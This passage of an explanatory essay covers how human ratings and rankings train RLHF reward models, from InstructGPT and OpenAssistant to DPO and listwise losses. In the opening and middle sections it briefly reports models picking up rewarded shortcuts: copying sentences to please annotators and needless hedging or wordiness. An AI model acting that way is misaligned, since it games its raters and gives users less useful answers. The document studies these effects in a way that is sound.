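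That doesn't explain why annotators also preferred copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators used copying as a shortcut, since it is quicker to spot a familiar sentence than to check a paraphrase. The team didn't notice this in time, partly because the policy kept changing during training and annotators had to judge its new output quickly. The recorded choices don't show whether an annotator picked a summary for its accuracy or for its familiar sentences. The researchers suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it, which would at least record a reason.

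OpenAI's follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used pairwise comparisons. In one set of Reddit summaries, a measure of copying matched an annotator's preference on 56.4% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance, while two annotators agreed on 70.8%. This suggests that people judging summaries don't always strongly prefer copying. However, the change of format may have contributed little to this result, because the researchers also worked much more closely with their annotators.

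A programming error by Ziegler and colleagues reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what annotators liked least. The instructions told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model was soon producing nothing else while the researchers slept. More careful annotators could not have prevented this, because the form only let them pick the best of four continuations, even when all four were obscene. The team proposed letting any annotator stop the training, as workers in Toyota's factories can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

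### InstructGPT: a rating, then a ranking

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the four narrow tasks with whatever customers asked of OpenAI's models, from brainstorming to rewriting a text. Customers wrote about 26,600 of the prompts used to train the reward model, and contract annotators wrote the other 6,600. The team chose these annotators with a screening test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments.

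Annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained sexual content or gave harmful advice. They then ranked the responses by moving them into numbered slots, with 1 as the best. The published screenshot shows a partly finished ranking of summaries of an article about parrots.

Annotators probably ranked more carefully because the ratings and questions had them check each response for specific faults first. WMT's annotators had ranked five translations without that preparation. But the extra questions took time, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether they improved the rankings.

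Each ranking covered between four and nine responses. Four responses make six pairs and nine make 36, so the 33,000 prompts could yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the team removed ties. Collecting the same number of comparisons separately would have cost far more. But pairs from the same ranking share many of the same responses, and the reward model overfitted until the team kept each ranking's pairs together in training.

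To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one annotator judge most of the comparisons. If that annotator misread the prompt, all 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers could be affected, and nothing in the data would show the mistake. The team acknowledged that more labels per example would have shown where people disagree.

Only the rankings trained the reward model. The team used the 1-to-7 ratings to evaluate finished models, for example to compare InstructGPT with models trained on public collections of language tasks. But ratings did help train another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI's index of its models, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), it was trained to imitate human-written examples and model responses that annotators had rated 7 out of 7. Ratings suit that purpose better than rankings, because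 the top-ranked response may only be the least bad of the set. For text-davinci-003, OpenAI went back to reward models trained on comparisons.

### How well the rankings worked

A second group of annotators, hired through the same companies but without the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the contractors who supplied the training data. If annotators would agree half the time by chance, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.55 and 0.45. The screening test may have helped select people who handled sensitive material well, but annotators evidently didn't need it to agree with one another.

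Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could predict the preferences of people who hadn't helped train it. They split the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of unseen annotators 69.6% of the time. They were nearly as good at predicting an unseen annotator's choice as another annotator would be. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar result. Its larger reward model agreed with an annotator 69.7% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

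However, the unseen annotators came from much the same group as the original ones. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. More than 96% of the training data was in English. We can't infer from the small drop in accuracy how well the reward model would predict the preferences of, say, retired teachers in Brazil.

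Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples showing how to follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Annotators who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

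Comparing InstructGPT with a model trained only on responses written by the contractors shows the effect of the rankings better than comparing it with GPT-3, because InstructGPT had also learned from those responses. InstructGPT beat that model 73.4% of the time, so the stages that used the rankings made a large difference of their own. Ouyang and colleagues did not train another model on ratings or on separate pairwise comparisons, so it is unclear whether a different format would have done as well.

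Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from what annotators had rewarded. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had partly caused this hedging by telling annotators to reward admissions of uncertainty. For ChatGPT, trainers ranked two or more alternative versions of a message from a conversation. OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that the chatbot was often too wordy, and blamed this partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Like the copying summarizer, these models picked up habits that nobody had asked for. But these explanations come from the developers, who did not test them by retraining the models on different judgments.

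Rankings are also of little use if all the responses are bad or if nobody can judge them. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two of InstructGPT's creators, Ryan Lowe said that ranking one terrible summary above another doesn't help much. It is better to first have people write good summaries for the model to imitate. Long Ouyang worried about a model reviewing a programmer's code when a contractor would need hours to judge the review, or couldn't judge it at all. Models now routinely review code, which they couldn't do when he gave the interview.

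### OpenAssistant: three people rank the same replies

OpenAI kept most of its rankings private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, built by more than 13,500 volunteers. The volunteers wrote nearly all of the messages, playing both the user and the assistant. Other volunteers then ranked competing replies to the same message by dragging them into order from best to worst.

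Volunteers were instructed to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and not to rank replies by length. They were to rank a reply of "I don't know" below a correct reply but above a wrong one. They could also mark all the replies as factually incorrect, which added some information about absolute quality that a ranking lacks. Volunteers also rated single messages on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humor, politeness and harmlessness. The project stored these ratings for later use and trained its reward models on the rankings.

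Under the project's published settings, each set of replies needed three rankings. Kilcher and colleagues merged them with a variant of *ranked pairs*, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman described in 1987. For each pair of replies, the program counts how many volunteers prefer each one, then sorts the results from the strongest majority to the weakest. It accepts the results in that order, skipping any that would form a cycle with those already accepted.

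Suppose two volunteers rank three replies in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer both A and B to C, so the program accepts those two results first. A beats B by two votes to one, and the program accepts that result next because it creates no circle. The merged order is A, B, C.

As in the WMT contests, individually consistent rankings can still combine into a circle. If three volunteers rank the replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The program accepts two of these results and skips the last. Because all three majorities are the same size, the winner depends on which result the program happens to process last. Every circle with three volunteers and three replies takes this form, so the method's main advantage, giving large majorities priority over small ones, helps only when there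 are more volunteers and majorities can differ in size.

Merging three volunteers' rankings, unlike using a single ranking as InstructGPT did, protects the data from one careless volunteer, but it triples the work. It also hides disagreement, because the released data gives each reply's place in the merged order. Reply A comes directly above reply B whether the volunteers preferred it three votes to none or two to one. A developer who wanted to give less weight to close decisions would need the original votes.

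The same settings allowed at most two replies to each message. Ranking two replies is a pairwise comparison, and merging three such rankings is a majority vote. The project changed its settings along the way, so this may not apply to all of the data, but anyone using it can't assume that every message has a long ranking.

Training on the rankings brought mixed results. Kilcher and colleagues compared a 30-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the volunteers' replies with one also trained with reinforcement learning. The second scored higher when an AI model judged the answers (1,068 points to 979) but solved fewer programming problems (15% to 20%). InstructGPT's gains had been larger and more consistent.

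Kilcher and colleagues thought the source of the replies might explain part of the gap. InstructGPT's annotators had ranked text written by OpenAI's models, but the OpenAssistant volunteers ranked text written by people. A reward model that has seen only human mistakes may not recognize the mistakes a language model makes. Ziegler and colleagues' earlier work on summarization gives this some support. On Reddit posts, annotators preferred a summarizer trained on judgments of its own output as it changed during training to one trained only on judgments of the original model's output, by about 64% to 36%. But results in that study varied considerably between training runs, and OpenAssistant differed from InstructGPT in many other ways, including its annotators. Among the 270 OpenAssistant contributors who answered a survey, 89% were male and the median age was 26.

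OpenAI later collected rankings with ties in a dataset called CoVal. A volunteer, sumuks, converted them into pairs in *coval-ha*, keeping a pair only if the two responses were at least two places apart. If A comes first, B second, and C and D tie for third, the conversion keeps only two of the six possible pairs, A over C and A over D. This discards the annotator's finest distinctions, which another annotator is most likely to dispute.

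## How is a ranking turned into a training signal?

A ranking gives only an order, but to train a reward model developers need a number, called the *loss*, that falls as the model's predictions get closer to the annotators' judgments. A training program computes the loss for a batch of judgments, works out how a small change to each parameter would affect it, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that returns a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

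Different losses use different parts of a ranking. Suppose an annotator ranks four of the wine-stain responses in the order A (clear and complete), B (correct), D (correct but wordy) and E (dangerous). The example leaves out C, which tied with B. Partway through training, the reward model gives the four responses rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. These rewards match the annotator's order, but the loss is still above zero because they make that order only probable.

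### Splitting the ranking into pairs

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to each one. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

pair loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r(w) is the reward of the response the annotator preferred, and r(l) is the reward of the other. The loss for a ranking is the average loss over its pairs.

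| Pairs | Gap in reward | Probability of the annotator's choice | Loss for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over D, D over E | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 |
| A over D, B over E | 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 |
| A over E | 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 |

The six losses add up to 1.242, so the average is 0.207.

Training pushes the two rewards in each pair apart with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. The strength is 0.27 for A over B and only 0.05 for A over E. If the model had scored B above A by the same gap, the strength would be 0.73. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong or narrowly gets right.

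The push to separate two responses' rewards weakens as the gap between them widens, but it never reaches zero. If a response wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so the formula sets no upper limit on that reward. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes a statistics program that keeps every score finite by adding imaginary comparisons with a hypothetical item. Developers of reward models more often stop training early instead.

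The pair loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so it doesn't set a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set one before the reinforcement learning stage by shifting all rewards so that the responses written by their contractors averaged zero.

### Why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted

A model *overfits* when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that don't help with new ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, their reward model overfitted before it had finished a single pass through the data. In a ranking of K responses, each response belongs to K−1 pairs, so with nine responses, one pass could adjust the model eight separate times on the same response.

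They solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so that the whole ranking contributed to a single adjustment. Accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably. Training also took less computation, because the model could score each of the nine responses once and reuse those scores in all 36 pairs. Scoring both responses separately for every pair would take 72 calculations.

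Averaging the pair losses has a separate purpose. Lambert points out that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate training because they produce more pairs. A ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

### The probability of the whole order

The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability for an entire ranking, so developers don't have to split it. It takes its name from the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce. The model describes an annotator who picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left:

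P(A, B, D, E) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(D) + e^r(E)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(D) + e^r(E)) × e^r(D) / (e^r(D) + e^r(E))

With rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the three factors are 64.4%, 66.5% and 73.1%. Their product, 31.3%, is the probability of the annotator's order, compared with 4.2% if all 24 orders were equally likely. The loss is again the negative logarithm, so the three factors contribute 0.440, 0.408 and 0.313, for a total of 1.161. With only two responses, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

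The 1.161 is a sum of three terms, while the 0.207 from pair splitting is an average of six, so the two aren't comparable. The six pair losses sum to 1.242, which is closer to 1.161.

If the annotator picks only the best of the four, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, the loss is only the first factor's share, 0.440. This is the standard *softmax* loss for choosing one option from several. It pushes A's reward up by 0.356 and pushes the others down in proportion to their chances of winning, by 0.237 for B, 0.087 for D and 0.032 for E. B gets the largest push down, even though it is the second-best response, because it has the highest chance of winning after A. In the full Plackett–Luce loss, the second factor pushes B back up by 0.335.

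The next table shows how each loss changes if the reward model swaps two of its rewards while the annotator's order stays the same.

| Rewards for A, B, D, E | Average pair loss | Plackett–Luce loss | Best-of-four loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 (correct order) | 0.207 | 1.161 | 0.440 |
| 1, 2, 0, −1 (A and B swapped) | 0.374 | 1.923 | 1.440 |
| 2, 1, −1, 0 (D and E swapped) | 0.374 | 2.161 | 0.440 |
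| −1, 1, 0, 2 (A and E swapped) | 1.707 | 6.975 | 3.440 |

Pair splitting treats mistakes at the top and bottom of the ranking the same. The best-of-four loss doesn't change when the model scores the toxic bleach mixture above a merely wordy answer, because the annotator's choice of A doesn't show which of D and E is better. The Plackett–Luce loss rises for both mistakes, but it rises less when A and B change places, because B's higher reward then makes it more likely to win the second round.

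Plackett–Luce assumes Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the other items on offer don't affect a choice between two. Near-identical responses can violate this axiom. Suppose A and B are equally good and C repeats B almost word for word. Plackett–Luce gives A one chance in three of coming first, but an annotator who is choosing between two approaches might put A first half the time. Responses from the same model are often this similar. Pair splitting has a related weakness, since it counts A's wins over B and C as separate pieces of evidence.

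### Ten pairs are not ten judgments

A ranking of five responses gives ten pairwise comparisons, but they aren't independent. Ten independent comparisons could come out in 1,024 ways. Only 120 of these are possible orders of five responses, and the other 904 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking of five therefore holds at most log2 120, or about 6.9, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs but holds at most about 18.5 bits.

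The pairs also share their errors. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives an equivalent description of Plackett–Luce, in which the annotator perceives each response's true score plus a random error, then sorts the responses by perceived score. With five responses, there are only five errors, and they affect all ten pairs. If the annotator happens to overrate D, it may rank above both A and B. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and D, D ranks above both 9.0% of the time under Plackett–Luce. If each comparison had its own independent error, D would beat both only 3.2% of the time.

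This makes it hard to say how much a long ranking should count. InstructGPT averaged the pair losses within each ranking, so a ranking of nine responses had the same weight as a ranking of four, although it can hold four times as much information. Summing the pair losses would have given it six times the weight. Plackett–Luce avoids this problem because its loss is the log-probability of the whole ranking.

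### What pair splitting loses

Pair splitting treats dependent pairs as independent, but in theory it still learns the right rewards, provided that it keeps every pair and that Plackett–Luce describes the annotators correctly. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed a simplified reward model, a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, in which training only has to find the weights. They proved that both pair splitting and the full Plackett–Luce loss approach the true weights as the number of rankings grows. With large datasets, however, the estimates from pair splitting vary more from one sample of rankings to another, so developers who use it need more rankings to reach the same precision.

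Zhu and colleagues checked this with simulated rankings of four and nine items, using 10 to 500 rankings at a time. Plackett–Luce had the smaller error as the data grew, and its advantage was larger with nine items. However, the simulated annotators followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, which real ones may not. Each item also had only three features, while a real reward model learns its own features during training. The result is a good reason to try the full loss on long rankings, but it doesn't show how much InstructGPT would have gained from it.

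Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, explain why splitting rankings into pairs works. The method finds the scores at which each item's average place in the data equals the average place that the scores predict. Dependence between the pairs doesn't distort this average, but makes it less precise than the number of pairs would suggest. Their theory covers items that appear in many rankings, such as racehorses. A response to a prompt usually appears in only one ranking, so a reward model has to learn mostly from similar responses elsewhere.

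Saving computation is not a strong reason to split here. Nearly all the computation in training a reward model goes into scoring the responses, and once the nine rewards are known, either loss takes very little extra arithmetic. Han and Xu avoided the full likelihood for races with 14 horses only because measuring the uncertainty of its estimates involves all of the roughly 87 billion possible finishing orders.

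### Which pairs are safe to keep

Developers often keep only some of the pairs, and the selection can bias the scores. Statisticians call splitting a ranking into pairs *rank breaking*. They call a selection of pairs *consistent* if the estimated scores approach the true ones as data accumulates.

If responses B and C are equally good and response A beats either of them two times out of three, Plackett–Luce gives the orders A-B-C and A-C-B a probability of 1/4 each, B-A-C and C-A-B 1/6 each, and B-C-A and C-B-A 1/12 each. The table shows how often A appears to beat B, depending on which pairs developers keep from these rankings.

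| Pairs kept from each ranking | A's wins over B (true rate 66.7%) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 66.7% | Yes |
| The best response against each of the others | 66.7% | Yes |
| Neighbors only | 62.5% | No |
| The best response against the worst | 75.0% | No |

Keeping only neighboring pairs makes A's lead over B look smaller than it is. Those pairs are enough to reconstruct the whole order, but they leave out the comparison between A and B whenever C comes between them, and A ranks higher in three-quarters of those cases. Keeping only the best and worst makes the lead look larger than it is.

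*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues) proved that neighboring pairs give correct scores only if all the items are equally good. It also tested the selections of pairs on simulated rankings and on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Neighboring pairs alone did worst on both. On the sushi data, the full Plackett–Luce method came closest to the right scores, but it had an advantage because the paper defined the right scores as that method's own result on all 5,000 rankings.

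Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, found the exact rule for which comparisons to use under Plackett–Luce. If developers compare the response at a given rank with any response below it, they must compare it with every response below it and weight those comparisons equally. An annotator could therefore rank only the top two of nine responses and leave the other seven unordered, which would yield 15 usable pairs.

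The conversion of OpenAI's CoVal rankings breaks this rule because it kept only pairs at least two places apart. With three responses, that leaves only the comparison between the best and the worst. This may remove some of the annotators' mistakes, but it probably also exaggerates the gaps between responses. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) concludes that when an item's place affects whether comparisons involving it are kept, the scores will be biased but the order may still be right. The right order is enough for picking the best of several responses, but not for reinforcement learning, where exaggerated rewards weaken the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

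Zhao and Xia show that keeping all pairs is also the right choice if annotators' errors follow a normal or other symmetric distribution, instead of the one Plackett–Luce assumes. Since nobody knows the true distribution, InstructGPT's method is a cautious choice, though it may be less efficient than the full likelihood.

### What happens to ties

Dropping tied pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, throws away information. In the full wine-stain ranking, the annotator ranked B and C equally, but the reward model gets no direct signal to score them alike.

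A simple alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each response:

tie loss = −½ log σ(r(B) − r(C)) − ½ log σ(r(C) − r(B))

This loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 0.813 when they differ by 1, so training with it pulls them together. A more thorough solution gives ties their own probability, as Turner and colleagues do in their extension of Plackett–Luce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) includes ties in language model training. In its experiments, two AI models, Llama and Qwen, labeled the ties by assessing whether two responses were equally good.

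Developers can also treat a tie as an order that the annotator didn't report. They then add up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every order consistent with the ranking. One tie between B and C allows only two orders, so this is easy for most human rankings. But ten tied items allow 3.6 million orders. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on product recommendation systems, describes the method as infeasible even for moderately large sets of equally preferred items.

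If a tie does hide an order, dropping the tied pair is not enough to avoid bias. Khetan and Oh studied such partial rankings, including some from star ratings, and showed that weighting all the remaining pairs equally can leave an error that no amount of data removes. Their remedy finds each response that ranks clearly above or below each of the others, and compares it only with the responses below it. In the wine-stain ranking, this keeps A's four wins and D's win over E, but discards the undisputed wins of B and C over D and E.

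The theory assumes that developers decide in advance which places in the ranking the annotator leaves unordered. InstructGPT's annotators chose for themselves when to mark a tie. Ouyang and colleagues didn't report how often they did, so the size of any bias this caused in the reward model is unknown.

### Predicting ratings directly

A reward model can also learn from ratings without comparing anything. Developers first standardize each annotator's ratings as z-scores, as WMT does, and then train the model to predict the z-score of each response. The loss is the squared error:

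rating loss = (r − z)²

Suppose the annotator who rated A, B, D and E as 5, 4, 4 and 1 has an average rating of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The standardized ratings are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5. The reward model's scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 have squared errors of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, so the average loss is 0.75. Three-quarters of the loss comes from E, whose standardized rating is much lower than the model's score of −1.

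With pair splitting, every pair that includes A pushes its reward above 2, while regression lowers it to 1.5 and stops there. Regression also moves B and D to the same reward because the annotator gave both a 4, even though the ranking puts B above D. The regression loss also depends on the absolute level of the rewards, so adding 10 to all of them would make it very large.

A model that predicts ratings also has to learn which prompts are easy, because easy prompts tend to get higher-rated responses. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels out this effect. Standardizing each annotator's ratings can also introduce error. If an annotator happened to receive unusually good responses, their high ratings look like generosity, and standardizing lowers them.

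### Making pairs from ratings

Many developers collect ratings and then train on pairs made from them. The best-known example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset rated by OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than by people. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, responded to each of 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score. It received all four responses together, to keep its standards consistent, and had to give a reason for each rating.

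To train a reward model, Cui and colleagues averaged the four ratings of each response and paired the responses to the same prompt. The four responses to a prompt make six pairs, so the dataset could have produced 383,802 pairs. They obtained 340,025, probably because most of the remaining pairs were ties.

They also kept some of the information about the size of the gaps by adding a *margin* to the Bradley–Terry loss:

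margin loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l) − m)

The margin *m* is the difference between the two average ratings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If A and E have a margin of 1, a gap of 3 between their rewards gives a loss of 0.127, compared with 0.049 if the margin is zero. Training therefore pushes the rewards of a very good response and a dangerous one further apart than those of two responses that GPT-4 rated almost the same. Cui and colleagues set the margin to zero for datasets that contained only an order.

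*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a small chat model of the same name, popularized a simpler conversion. For each UltraFeedback prompt, it paired the response that had the highest average rating with one of the other three, chosen at random. Choosing at random, instead of always using the lowest-rated response, was meant to make the pairs more varied and the task harder for the model. With rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, A has an average loss of 0.163 when paired at random but only 0.049 when paired with E, so random pairing leaves the model more to learn.

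Zhao and Xia's rule also supports the random choice. Over many prompts, choosing at random compares the best response equally often with those in second, third and fourth place, which is consistent under Plackett–Luce. Always using the worst response would exaggerate the gaps. Tunstall and colleagues don't make this argument, and GPT-4's ratings may not follow Plackett–Luce.

Keeping only one of the six possible pairs leaves the other five unused. In the wine-stain example, the model might learn that A is better than E, but the training data would not include a direct comparison between the wordy response and the dangerous one. Researchers still use this version of the data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. Whether such converted ratings make good reward models has to be tested by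 experiment.

### Training the policy without a reward model

Zephyr had no separate reward model. Tunstall and colleagues used the pairs to train the policy itself, with a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. For any reward *r*, mathematicians can write down the policy that best achieves this goal:

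π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response *y* to prompt *x*, π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The equation can be turned round to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between them. The remaining term measures how much more likely the policy is to write the response than the starting model was. Developers can put this term into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the reward and adjust the policy directly.

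Tunstall and colleagues set β to 0.1. For A's reward to exceed B's by 1, the policy must then have raised the probability of A relative to B by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. In a response of 200 tokens, the probability of each token needs to rise by only about 5% to produce this factor.

The same substitution works for a full ranking. An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* puts the new reward into the Plackett–Luce formula, and Z(x) cancels in every factor:

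ranking loss = −log of the product, over each place k, of e^s(k) / (e^s(k) + e^s(k+1) + … + e^s(K)), where s(k) = β log(π(y_k|x) / π_ref(y_k|x))

*C2-DPO* (2025) writes the loss for a ranking as a series of ordinary classification losses. The model has to identify the best of all K responses, then the best of the remaining K−1, and so on. A developer with existing classification software therefore needs little new code to train on rankings.

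RRHF, a method that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, needs neither a reward model nor a starting model for comparison. It scores each response by the average log-probability that the policy gives to its tokens, and penalizes the policy whenever a worse response scores higher than a better one. Suppose A, B, D and E score −1.2, −1.0, −1.5 and −1.4. B is worse than A but scores 0.2 higher, and E is worse than D but scores 0.1 higher, so the ranking loss is 0.3. Once the order is right, the ranking loss is zero and does not push the policy to widen the gaps. RRHF also trains the policy to imitate the best response.

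Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), also from 2023, puts the same average log-probabilities into the Plackett–Luce formula. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps between these averages even after the policy ranks the responses correctly. Like RRHF, PRO adds a loss for imitating the top response, which helps prevent the policy from matching the ranking just by making the worse responses less likely, without improving its own writing.

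### Listwise training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to develop training on whole rankings, often called *listwise* training. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies the ranking form of DPO to a new kind of data, ordered series of video captions. *STAIF* (2026), which trains models to follow complicated instructions, uses only the first Plackett–Luce factor. This factor compares one good response with a group of worse ones, so the worse ones don't need to be ranked.

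Other work changes the assumptions behind the formula. DPO has a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model, and *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) replaces it with a wider family of measures. The paper also describes RCPO, a method by Tang and Feng that can use alternatives to Plackett–Luce, including Mallows models. A Mallows model starts from one central order and gives other orders a lower probability the more pairs they reverse. It might suit annotators who agree on the correct order and occasionally make mistakes, but it has no natural way to show that E is far worse than D.

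*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method that allows for errors in the order of a ranked list. Such errors are a realistic concern when most rankings come from a single annotator, as they did for InstructGPT. Earlier methods of this kind mostly worked with pairs and allowed for unreliable prompts or comparisons.

Even accurate rankings can conflict because people want different things. One annotator may put the most detailed response first and another the shortest, and a single set of rewards can only be a compromise between them. *MoPLEx* (2026) instead fits several Plackett–Luce models, each with its own rewards, and estimates which one best explains each ranking. With three such models and five responses, every training step would need 15 full calculations by the language model. *MoPLEx* reduces the number of full calculations by computing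 exact scores for a few responses and using them to approximate the rest. Its experiments tested this approach on models with up to 34 billion parameters.

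## What goes wrong when people score or rank several answers?

Many of an annotator's errors come from the form they fill in, and collecting more judgments on the same form repeats those errors. The training formulas instead treat an annotator's errors as random, so that they average out over enough judgments.

### Ratings: one scale, many standards

Two annotators mean the same thing by a rating of 4 only if they draw the lines between levels in the same places. Denkowski and Lavie (2010), in *Choosing the Right Evaluation for Machine Translation*, describe a difficulty with WMT's early adequacy scale. Suppose a long translation is perfect except that it omits the word "not". Under the scale's definitions, one annotator could rate it 4 because most of the meaning is there, and another could rate it 1 because it states the opposite. Written definitions for each level, often called *anchors*,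 reduce these differences but can't cover every case.

Developers can correct for consistently strict or generous annotators by converting ratings to z-scores, but this can also remove real information. Suppose two annotators both rate the four harmless wine-stain responses 5, but one rates the toxic response 1 and the other rates it 4. If these are their only ratings, both sets become +0.5 for each harmless response and −2 for the toxic one. The conversion removes the difference between the first annotator, who thought the bleach mixture was a very poor answer, and the second, who thought it was a good one.

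A milder correction subtracts each person's average score without changing the spread of their scores. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on a 1980 US survey, discusses this as a way to adjust for people who rate everything as important. The correction would preserve the difference between the 1 and the 4, but annotators who like extreme scores would have more influence on training.

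An annotator's standard can also drift. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards, while people's preferences change with experience. A mediocre response may look like a 4 after an hour of poor ones but a 3 after an hour of excellent ones. A z-score doesn't correct this if it uses one average for the whole day. Developers can detect drift by slipping the same few responses into the work at intervals.

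Ratings also bunch together. Survey researchers use the term *satisficing* for settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. The easiest way to do this on a rating form is to give everything the same score, such as a 3, and people do so more often toward the end of a long questionnaire. No single rating looks wrong, so the problem is visible only across many ratings.

Careful annotators also produce bunched ratings when most responses are good. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, note that the best items may all get the top score, which makes them impossible to tell apart. It is easy to rate a climate denier's post as harmful and a climate scientist's talk as reliable. It is harder, but more useful, to decide which of two good explanations of climate change a language model should produce more often. Bunching presumably gets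 worse as models improve, because more of their responses deserve a 4 or a 5.

A finer scale leaves more room for such distinctions. NIST, for example, moved its adequacy ratings from five points to seven. Averaging several ratings has a similar effect. UltraFeedback averages four ratings, which allows 17 possible values, and it lost at most 11% of its pairs to ties. But people don't necessarily use the extra levels. In survey experiments, people spread their ratings out more on both 10-point and 100-point scales if they first ranked the items or picked the most and least important ones. InstructGPT's annotators rated first and ranked afterwards.

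### Rankings: more to read and remember

A strict annotator and a generous one can produce the same ranking, so ranking avoids most of the problems with scales. But the work grows quickly with the number of responses. Even with the most efficient method, sorting five responses by comparing two at a time can take seven comparisons, and sorting nine can take 19. If each of the nine is 300 words long, the annotator has to keep track of 2,700 words. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate that ranking a list of values takes three times as long as rating it.

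Denkowski and Lavie found that long sentences caused even more trouble in WMT's rankings than in its ratings. Annotators who couldn't hold several long translations in mind broke them into phrases and judged those instead. Different people divided the sentences differently, and the same person couldn't reliably divide them the same way again, so many rankings contradicted each other. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, fell from 0.37 in 2007 and 2008 to 0.32 in 2009, which Denkowski and Lavie attribute to the growing number of similar systems.

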